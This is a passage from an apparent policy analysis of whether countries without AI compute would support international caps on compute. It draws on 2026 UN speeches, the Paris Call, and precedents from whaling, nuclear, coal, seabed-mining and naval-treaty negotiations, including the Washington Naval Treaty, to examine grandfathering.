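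States without compute do not seem to have been any keener to sign than the rest. Of the 32 countries with AI data centres in the Oxford count, at least four signed (Australia, Germany, Singapore and South Africa), or one in eight. Of the 160 or so countries without one, at most 16 signed, or one in ten. The two rates are too close to mean much, and hosting a data centre is different from having public money in one. But if a lack of compute made governments eager to control frontier AI, one would expect the countries without data centres to have signed at a higher rate.

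The sponsors themselves want more compute. In March Norway agreed with Canada, another signatory, to explore "expanding access to AI compute capacity" (Norwegian government, 2026). Norway and Finland also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical raw materials for AI (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). In November Norway and Britain announced that they would cooperate on compute, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is consistent with the appeal, since a country can want a few giant models under control and also want a larger share of the world's chips. But it would make a cap on the total stock of chips awkward for Norway to propose.

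### Four demands at the United Nations

Governments at the General Assembly asked for slower development, a voice in the rules, access to the technology, and freedom to build. They often made these demands in the same speech, but the demands imply different policies on compute. Only the demand for slower development leads naturally to a cap.

The clearest statement came from France's foreign minister, who told the UN Security Council on 23 September that capabilities must develop in step with the human ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, Xinhua. France used its turn as Council president to hold the meeting, which was about frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including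 loss of human control.

France's support for slowing down is odd, because the day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. The Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that he also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models. The two positions are consistent if the leading states slow down while France catches up. Under the net-gain rule, a state that is behind would get a positive position effect from a limit that holds back only the states in front. France may simply be worried about safety, but we can't tell from its speeches which motive matters more.

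Pakistan was the other government to take slower development seriously, and it attached a condition. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must stay in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He then warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. If a few set the pace and restrictions held everyone else back, Dar argued, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. (Pakistan has long objected on similar grounds to a treaty on material for nuclear weapons.)

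So Pakistan might accept a limit on the size of the largest training runs, which would restrict American and Chinese companies years before it restricted anyone in Pakistan. But a freeze on national stocks of chips would be the gatekeeping that Dar described. "Pacing" covers both, and Dar did not have to choose between them because nobody had proposed either one to him.

Demands for a voice were much more common. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in making them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. In form, this is the most ambitious proposal in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection, but they quote nothing from him about what the convention would limit. Dar said that decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals",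 and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN.

A government that wants a voice could support or oppose a cap, but it could hardly support one that others run. Mottley's principle rules out the two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty. The related draft with a mostly elected council of 15 would suit her better. States like Barbados might therefore care less about the size of the limit than about who can change it.

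The poorest countries quoted were mainly concerned with access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed fund to build up poorer countries' abilities. South Korea, which is far richer and has its own national programme, offered to set up a global AI hub so that no country missed the basic benefits.

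How a cap would affect access depends on its design. A ban on very large training runs would still let Bangladesh rent chips and run existing models, perhaps more cheaply than now. A cap on the stock of chips would tend to make computing time scarcer and more expensive, which would affect poor customers first. Suminwa had another reason to favour data centres. She linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, which her country sells. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection and wanted more of the minerals to be processed in Africa. Both countries own little compute but hope to earn money from the compute that others build.

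India, Nigeria and Argentina stressed the freedom to build AI. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. He objected to government control of innovation in general, so his objection would probably apply to a compute cap whether or not Argentina had invested in compute.

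Nigeria is the most direct counterexample to the idea that states without compute want limits. It has no AI data centres in the Oxford count, yet Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that AI could be used to wage war, then listed what it could do for health care, education, farming and government. Under the pollution theory, a state with so little to lose and so little fear would be a bystander, but Shettima did not speak like one. Nigeria seems to place a high value on compute it has yet to build, which would not show up in data on existing data centres or public spending.

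### The United States and China

The United States, the country with the most compute, was the loudest opponent of international limits. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." At the Security Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

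China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took a softer tone, calling for solidarity and equal weight for development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. China has also started a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with Pakistan among the founding members. Russia, by contrast, wanted each state to decide on controls for itself.

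Rank in the AI race predicts these positions better than state investment does. If state investment mattered most, China should have been the more hostile of the two, because its government has funded much more of the effort. International rules made now would mostly restrain the leader, so a government in second place has little to lose by speaking warmly about them. Supporting "governance" was also easy because nobody at the meeting, including China, had proposed a numerical limit.

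Trump objected to a global scheme, which left room for bilateral deals. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents among the developments around the September session. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported a more specific claim from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that the two sides had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement.

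These reports don't address the amount of compute, but they do suggest that if Washington ever discussed a cap, it would rather do so with Beijing than with 190 other governments, which would leave most non-investors with no say. Støre seemed aware of this problem. He told Norwegian journalists that progress depended heavily on the United States and China, and pointed out that an agreement in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, would at least include the United States.

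### The Paris Call

Macron tried again on 9 November. About 50 people, among them heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a meeting that ended in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies signed as well, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (Early counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six states and ten companies.)

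The Paris signatories went into more detail than those in September. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training. That last promise comes closest to a limit on training in either declaration, but it lets developers decide when to shut a model down. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

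Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The two governments with the most disclosed public investment in AI each signed one of the two declarations, the United Arab Emirates in September and Japan in November. Sierra Leone, at the other end of the scale, signed the same declaration as Japan. The lists of signatories don't show which governments had billions at risk, which is roughly what one would expect, since neither declaration threatened those investments. The opening paragraph of the Paris declaration even describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic progress, a description an investor state would welcome.

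### Pushers for something weaker

This record gives little support to the prediction that non-investors push for caps. Barbados, Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria have little compute to lose, but in the quoted passages of their speeches they wanted a voice, access or room to grow. Norway, France and Pakistan spoke most clearly about the pace of AI development. Norway wants more compute, France wants to join the race, and Pakistan wanted guarantees first.

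A defender of the theory could reply that it predicts that only states that believe in the danger will push. This reply works better for Nigeria than for Kenya or Moldova, whose leaders signed the statement that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security". They may think that testing and incident reports can handle those risks, in which case they did push, but for something much weaker than a cap. The experts invited to the Security Council gave them little reason to ask for more. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face recommended measures such as common standards, better incident reporting and agreements on safer designs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such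 as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

These states may also have stayed silent for fear of annoying the United States. Many depend on American chips or protection, and Trump had made his opposition to international controls very clear. Asking for a cap could put that support at risk, even if they would lose almost nothing from the cap itself. Speeches and declarations don't show whether a silent state doesn't want a cap or wants one but sees no point in saying so.

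States without compute investments at least had proposals to draw on. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Researchers had also proposed that middle powers act together by treaty. A small state with no compute and few ties to Washington could have included either idea in its speech with almost no downside. If any did, the published summaries omit it. That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that a large group of non-investors would support a compute cap as soon as somebody proposed one. On this evidence, many of them would first want to know whether they could still build compute later, a concern that a count of present investments doesn't capture.

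## What happened when states with little to lose sought limits on others?

No government seems to have asked for a compute cap in 2026, but states with little to lose have tried to limit other countries' activities before. Such states outvoted the whaling countries in 1982 and wrote a ban on nuclear weapons without any nuclear-armed state in 2017. Some formed an alliance against coal power that same year, and a growing number now want a moratorium on deep-sea mining. These four cases are well known and leave out campaigns that collapsed early, so they don't show how often such efforts succeed, but they give a fair idea of how the states with the most to lose respond.

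### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission sets its members' catch limits, and changing them requires three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Whaling countries founded the Commission in the 1940s to manage their own hunt, but any government could join and get one vote.

The United States, which had already stopped commercial whaling, introduced the idea of a moratorium in international talks, according to *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S*. In July 1980 the Commission rejected a ban on all commercial whaling and, later that week, a moratorium on hunting sperm whales. The second vote was 14 for and 6 against, with 4 abstentions, according to a country-by-country report in Papers Past (1980), New Zealand's newspaper archive. Excluding abstentions, 70 percent voted in favor, and the proposal would have passed if one opponent had changed sides. The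 supporters included Switzerland, which has no coast. Another attempt the next year also fell short, according to Time's *Some significant steps are taken to save the whales*.

On 23 July 1982 supporters of a moratorium on commercial whaling finally won by 25 votes to 7, according to Reuters (1982). They needed 24 votes. At least eight more states took part than in 1980, and the yes votes rose by 11 while the no votes rose by one. Non-whaling countries had been joining the Commission, partly at the urging of conservation groups, and they gave up very little by joining.

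The new rule set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons, according to Today in Conservation's *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)* (2020). The industry therefore had about three years to wind down. But a member could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. The deadline was 4 November 1982, according to the notice in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. The rule took effect for all other members on 3 February 1983, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

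Peru dropped its objection in a deal that let it keep its quota of Bryde's whales for 1984, with a slight reduction for 1985, according to a 1983 report in Papers Past. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. Japan kept catching whales under an exception for scientific research, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

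Norway kept its objection and announced in 1993 that it would hunt commercially again. Fourteen members of the Commission expressed "profound regret", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds*. Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it had no exemption. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which gave it much the same freedom as Norway.

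The moratorium still changed a great deal. By 2006 only Japan, Norway and Iceland were whaling despite it, as Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. That year the members voted 33 to 32 that the ban was "no longer necessary", but lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, the same majority its supporters had failed to reach in 1980. It also helped that whaling was a small and shrinking industry by the 1980s, so most of the countries that stopped gave up little.

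### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for negotiations in December 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Draft Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons adopted by 122 Countries* (2017). In July 2017 the negotiating conference, which needed only a two-thirds majority, adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining.

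Most of the 122 states that voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons gave up almost nothing, because they had already promised not to acquire such weapons when they joined the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa, which had dismantled its own weapons decades earlier, still spoke of "incredible" pressure to stay away, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and its representative said that the treaty was incompatible with her country's commitments to NATO and that nobody could verify compliance.

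All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the UN treaty on nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States complained that it disregards the reality of international security threats, according to The National's *UN adopts treaty on nuclear weapons* (2017). They did not need to object formally or to bargain as Peru did, because a new treaty binds only the states that join it, however many vote for it. A Whaling Commission decision, by contrast, binds every member that fails to object.

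By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Together they are just over half the world's states, but at least 21 of the 122 states that voted for the text have neither signed nor joined it. Sweden and Switzerland both supported adoption, but neither is among the six European members and signatories listed in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Sweden has since joined NATO, so its stake in nuclear weapons has grown.

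Supporters argue that the treaty works by making nuclear weapons less respectable. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, who both work for the campaign that promoted the treaty, write in *One Year In* (2026) that its members are "bolstering norms" against the weapons. The first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but they did not agree on how to pay for it in the long run, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

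The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which favours the treaty, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing heavily in modernising and expanding their arsenals. It also finds that many of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's weapons, are becoming more directly involved. In February the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired without a successor. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 15,000 warheads in 2017 to somewhat over 12,000, but no party to the ban had any to scrap, and most of the fall came from the United States and Russia dismantling retired weapons.

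A norm may still be forming. The Monitor points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also took years to gain authority. After nine years, though, there is no clear sign that the nuclear ban has changed the behaviour of any nuclear-armed state.

### Who joins the coal alliance?

The Powering Past Coal Alliance offers better evidence on who joins, because enough countries use coal for researchers to compare members with non-members statistically. Canada and Britain founded it in 2017 with 27 national and subnational governments, according to the alliance's *Who we are*. Members promise to phase out power stations that burn coal without capturing the carbon, and to build no new ones. The promise is voluntary, and nobody can vote to impose it on a country.

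*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) studied the first 30 national members. Half had no coal power stations. The statistical test covered the 68 countries that had suitable data and got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. The researchers tried over a thousand combinations of ten possible predictors, such as income, coal production and the age of power stations.

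The best model with only two predictors used coal's share of electricity and a score from 0 to 12 for how openly and honestly the government functions, which comes from the organisation Freedom House. The formula is:

**log-odds of membership = −10.49 − 9.24 × coal share + 1.17 × government score**

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where zero means an even chance. A country with the top government score of 12 that gets 15 percent of its electricity from coal has log-odds of 2.2, or a 90 percent chance of being a member. If its coal share were 50 percent, the chance would fall to about a quarter. If the share stayed at 15 percent but the government score were 7, the chance would be 2 percent.

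So even a coal-using country with little to lose needed a government that could manage the closures and stand up to the coal industry before it would join. The benefits of closing coal stations predicted membership much less well. Members had cleaner air than other countries, so local pollution probably didn't persuade them to join. Jewell and colleagues conclude that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more than attractive membership benefits. In terms of the net-gain rule, lost returns explained membership better than avoided harm did.

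Choosing the best of a thousand models on 68 countries makes the result look somewhat better than it is, and a correlation does not show why governments joined. Later decisions are a fairer test. The model gave only five of the 18 largest coal users more than a 5 percent chance of joining: Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia. Three of the five have joined, as have at least two of the other 13, South Korea and the Czech Republic. South Korea runs the world's seventh-largest coal fleet, but coal's share of its electricity had dropped from 42.5 percent in 2015 to 30.5 percent when it joined, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance (2025). The model did reasonably well, though it would have missed Morocco, which joined in 2023 while getting more than 60 percent of its power from coal.

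The early pledges had very little direct effect. Jewell and colleagues estimated that they would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050, while the coal stations then operating worldwide would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimate of avoided emissions ranges from 0.1 to 4.5 billion tonnes, depending on how long a power station would otherwise have run. Most members had promised to close old stations at about the age they would have closed anyway. The Netherlands was the exception, promising to shut three that had opened in 2015.

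The alliance has since grown to 65 national governments. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) calculate in *Powering Past Coal Alliance* that these countries produce 11 percent of the world's coal power. China and India, the two largest users, remain outside. The United States, which joined under President Joe Biden, is still a member, although its present government promotes coal. Hoppe and Scheewel also cite a later estimate that an early phase-out by all signatories could save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2030. That is far more than the older figure, but it measures what members could save if they aligned with net-zero targets, not what their pledges had changed.

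Membership in the alliance seems to have mattered in some countries and not in others. Experts credit it with helping Morocco set a phase-out date of 2040, which is conditional on Morocco getting enough international support. Germany joined in 2019 but kept the 2038 date it had worked out domestically, eight years later than the alliance asks of rich countries. The alliance may also have influenced countries that never joined. The University of Sussex's *Fossil fuel phase-out clubs* notes that the alliance campaigned against coal power for four years before the 2021 UN climate conference called for a phase-down.

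One problem with a partial coalition is that when its members burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper for everyone else. Jewell and colleagues say their estimate leaves out this "waterbed effect". It could matter more for AI chips, because factories can't keep up with demand and another buyer would quickly take any chip that one country gives up.

### The deep-sea mining moratorium

Deep-sea mining is different because the industry hardly exists yet. Companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor, mainly in the Pacific. The International Seabed Authority, created by the UN's law-of-the-sea convention, governs mining outside national waters. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). China sponsors more contracts than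 any other state. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific countries, sponsor contracts hoping to earn revenue.

In July 2026 Mauritius and Mozambique brought the number of governments that want a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining to 45, according to a campaign group's count in The Ocean and Us' *Breaking! Mauritius and Mozambique Say NO to deep-sea mining* (2026). The Pulitzer Center's *'Madness': World Leaders Call for Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium at UN Ocean Summit* (2025) put the number at 37 in June 2025. Most of the 45 have no mining plans to give up. But Britain, France and Germany also want a moratorium or pause, even though they have sponsored exploration. Exploration costs little compared with a mine, so a state at that stage has spent relatively little to keep open the possibility of mining later, and it can wait.

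The supporters have not won a vote or even a proper debate. In July 2025 a few states blocked discussion of a moratorium at the Authority's assembly, according to a campaigners' statement carried by allAfrica. A year later Vanuatu proposed a stronger role for scientific evidence and traditional knowledge in the Authority's decisions, but governments failed to reach consensus, Greenpeace International (2026) reported.

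The same slow procedure has also held up mining. The Authority's council again delayed the rules for commercial mining in July 2026, while extending a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Members dispute whether the Authority could approve a mine without those rules, and so far it hasn't. The 45 governments therefore have something close to a moratorium inside the Authority without persuading the other side. Stalemate favours those who prefer the status quo, which for compute would be the builders, because they can keep building data centres while diplomats talk.

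The United States never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) describes how it has begun to license commercial mining of the Pacific seabed under its own law. Staying outside has worked for rich countries before. Industrialised states disliked the convention's mining terms and made their own arrangements. The convention came into force only in 1994, together with a second agreement that, according to Pecoraro and Shah (2026), "significantly watered-down" the provisions meant to help developing countries take part.

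Lawyers have suggested ways to constrain a state outside the convention. Mathlouthi argues that such a state must still prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, because customary international law imposes those duties on all states. In *Combating unregulated mining*, Wang (2026) proposes copying the rules against illegal fishing, which let governments close their ports and markets to offending fleets. Both ideas depend on other governments being willing to confront the United States.

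### Which features matter for compute?

| | How governments made the rule | What the states with most to lose did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whaling** | Three-quarters vote, with a right to object | Four objected, and two later withdrew | Most commercial whaling ended |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Two-thirds vote on a treaty that binds only its members | Stayed away | No clear effect on arsenals |
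| **Coal power** | Voluntary pledge | China and India stayed out; some large users joined | A few firmer closing dates |
| **Seabed mining** | No decision yet | The United States began licensing alone | No commercial mining under the Authority so far |

Whaling is the only case in which states with little to lose imposed a costly limit on others by voting. This was possible because the whaling countries were already members. An AI treaty would start without members, and the leading investors would read the voting rules before joining. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would reassure them. The related draft has a council of 15, where the other members could outvote the two main builders much as the non-whalers outvoted Japan. The United States voted with the majority in 1982, so it should recognize that risk.

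Non-investors might do better with a body that starts with limited powers. Investor states could join an institution that only tests models and collects incident reports, like the one in the Call for Control, and find years later that a majority wanted it to cap compute. Roughly the same thing happened to the whaling states. Outvoted states can leave, as Japan did in 2019, but leaving an established institution is usually harder than never joining.

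A right to object would make investor states more willing to join. Such a right kept the whaling countries inside the Commission, where others could bargain with them, and two of the four objectors later withdrew their objections. The damage an objection would do to a compute cap depends on who objects and what the cap limits. If it limited the total stock of chips, the world could tolerate an exempt state hosting a few thousand of them, as it tolerates Norway's hunt. An exemption would do more damage to a cap on training runs, because one exempt state with enough chips could train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

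American trade pressure helped to change Japan's position on whaling. The comparison is discouraging for non-investors because the United States is the country that a compute coalition would most need to persuade. Most other governments buy American chips and cloud services and have little to withhold. The Netherlands is an exception because it could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. But it was the only state to vote against the nuclear ban, citing its commitments to the US-led NATO alliance, so it would probably hesitate to withhold them against American wishes.

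The biggest difference is that limits on frontier AI depend on restraint by particular states. A country that stops whaling saves whales even if Norway continues, and closing a coal station cuts emissions a little even if China builds another. The coal alliance has 11 percent of coal power, and its closures do some good in proportion to that share. The danger from frontier AI comes mainly from the most capable models, which the United States and China build. A cap that every other state joined would cover only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute and could leave the largest training runs unchanged.

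Such a coalition could still stop its own members from becoming frontier builders. Members of the nuclear ban treaty make a similar commitment, and Morocco stopped planning new coal power stations. This would have some value if several more countries would otherwise start building frontier AI. But the coalition would be asking latecomers to give up the freedom to build that India and Nigeria defended at the United Nations, while the leading states gave up nothing.

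## Would invested states demand exemptions for what they have already built?

A cap without the United States and China would leave most of the world's AI compute untouched, so its supporters would have to offer those two something. The easiest offer may be permission to keep what they have already built. Lawyers use the term grandfathering for a new rule that exempts whatever existed, or was under construction, before a cut-off date. Governments have not yet held talks where they could ask for this, so the demand has to be inferred from what investor states would lose and from what governments asked for in two older negotiations, one over battleships and one over chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

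### Forms of grandfathering

A treaty can spare existing assets in several ways, and can combine them:

| Form | What a government would get under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Exempting existing stock | Its installed chips and finished models stay legal |
| Counting unfinished projects | Half-built data centres count as if they were running |
| Choosing the base year | Its limit is a percentage of the compute it had in a year that suits it |
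| Fixing shares by current holdings | Its share of the permitted total matches its share today |
| Phasing in | The full limit applies only after some years |

Investor states would disagree about which of these to ask for. A government with a running data centre wants its installed chips exempt, but it may be happy for other countries' unfinished sites to miss the cut-off, since they would later compete with its own. A government with a half-built campus gains nothing from an exemption for installed chips until it has installed some.

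States would have good reason to argue at length over the base year. If a state's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales have, moving the base year back by twelve months cuts its allowance by 60 percent. A state whose first big campus opened between the old and new dates would lose nearly all of its allowance.

### Fairness, consent and the rush to build

Exemptions like these are common in environmental law. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) gives the example of emissions trading, in which a new power plant may have to buy permits at auction while an existing plant gets them on the basis of its past emissions. Huber explains that lawmakers usually have to deal with businesses that are already operating and with owners who expected the old rules to last.

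One argument for grandfathering is fairness. A government that paid for a data centre in 2025 broke no rule, and it may have made promises to lenders and customers on the assumption that it could operate the facility. Another argument is that nobody can force a state to sign a treaty, so a state that would lose too much has to get something in return, whether or not it deserves it. Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *Grandfathering*, looked at arrangements ranging from long-lived village commons to climate negotiations, and concluded that grandfathering can be "the only possible mechanism for bringing stakeholders to the table".

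Research has found that allocating pollution permits by past use discourages early action, because a company that cuts pollution before the law takes effect gets fewer permits than one that waits. Similarly, under a compute cap with shares fixed by current holdings, a government that held off building because it thought frontier AI was dangerous would get a smaller share than one that built as fast as it could.

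A related objection is that grandfathering gives the most to whoever did the most to cause the problem. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his strong defence of property, thought that taking something first creates a right to it only if others end up no worse off. Pollution clearly does leave others worse off, and people who fear frontier AI would say the same about compute. SWP (2005), a German foreign policy institute, describes grandfathering as unacceptable to the countries of the South from the start of the climate negotiations. States have had a similar dispute over existing stocks of nuclear material.

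Owners who expect an exemption for whatever exists on the cut-off date also have a reason to build more before then. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, study this problem for natural resources and propose "reverse-grandfathering", which favours users who held back. They find that it leaves much larger resource stocks than either ordinary grandfathering or an auction. The leading builders would be hard to persuade, though, because they would lose the most under this scheme, and the exemption was meant to win their consent.

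In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Nash and Revesz examine how the American Clean Air Act treated existing plants, and they take a middle position. They argue that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness does not justify it. An exemption for particular AI chips would be limited in time, because the chips last only a few years. But if owners could replace worn-out chips, the exemption would last indefinitely. If the treaty also counted chips instead of computing power, the amount of exempt computing power would grow, since one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does the work of more than two H100s.

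### The battleship Mutsu

When the Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers scrap all the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building and start no new ones for ten years. Under his proposal, the United States, Britain and Japan would keep fleets in the ratio 10:10:6.

Hughes insisted that he had not picked the ratio. In a telegram that month, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that his government had "taken the existing naval strength as it stands" and added unfinished ships according to their progress. A half-built ship counted as half a ship, according to a press report in Papers Past. This method put Japan nearer 50 percent of the American figure than 60, so Hughes presented the offer of 60 percent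 as generous. Japan wanted slightly more than 60 percent because of its geographical position. Hughes replied that arguing from national needs would lead straight back to competitive building.

Fixing shares by current holdings is practical because governments can count ships, but they will never agree on how many each country needs. Still, the method of counting favoured some countries. Including unfinished ships helped the United States, which had a programme of sixteen. Britain had many ageing ships but could have claimed some superiority if the count had covered only the fleets at sea, as the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online points out.

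The dispute was over one Japanese battleship, the Mutsu. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as merely launched, but Japanese newspapers maintained that it was already in commission. The public was attached to it (even schoolchildren had donated money), and Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, pleaded for it because of the "intense feeling" at home, Papers Past reported. Japan accepted the ratio but would not give up the ship.

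Hughes's plan had allowed each of the three powers one recently completed ship. If Japan kept the Mutsu as well, it would have two ships whose design reflected the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Hughes told the other delegates on 12 December that the United States and Britain would then have to build ships. The next day he proposed finishing two American ships. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, objected that his country had nothing comparable, because the Hood was originally designed before Jutland. He asked to build two ships of a huge new type, the G3, and offered to scrap more old ships. Hughes held him to a limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

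The final terms are in the UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

| | Additional modern ships | Older ships given up in return | Long-term limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two, nearly complete | North Dakota, Delaware | 525,000 |
| Britain | Two, not yet started | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax, Centurion | 525,000 |
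| Japan | Mutsu | Older tonnage, at Balfour's request | 315,000 |

France and Italy got 175,000 tons each, so the limits stood in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

One exemption had become five, and the three powers ended up with eight of the newest ships instead of three. Japan's exemption also reduced its relative strength. Its fleet, including the Mutsu, came to 301,320 tons, or 60 percent of the tonnage the United States would have kept under the original list. Once the Americans had finished their two ships and scrapped two old ones, the figure fell to 57 percent. Still, New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond, thought Japan had made a good bargain and its objection was reasonable. He was also pleased for Britain, because the new ships would give its shipyards work, as Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* records.

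Some of the warships that governments offered to give up at the Washington Naval Conference were unlikely ever to be built. Britain formalised its orders for four G3 battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining counters, according to Navy General Board, and the Treasury had no intention of paying for them. They were still counted in the tonnage Britain was giving up. A government could likewise offer to give up an announced data centre that has a site but no construction under way.

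The Americans were more careful about money. Hughes first named the Washington as one of the two ships to finish, then replaced it with its sister, the West Virginia, because the navy had spent more on it. This was not necessarily the sunk cost mistake, since a ship with more money already in it usually needs less to complete, and a press report at the time described the West Virginia as cheaper to keep. The treaty also let each power convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". This was a sensible way to save part of an investment without keeping what the treaty was meant to limit.

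Despite its exemptions, the Washington Naval Treaty led the United States, Britain and Japan to give up about 70 existing or planned capital ships, and its limits on battleships largely held until the mid-1930s. The United States had a very large building programme, yet it opened the conference by offering to scrap most of it rather than asking to keep it. Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, and the treaty would give the country equality with Britain and a lead over Japan. An investor state that has begun to regret its spending on compute, or that likes the ranking a cap would fix, might make a similar offer.

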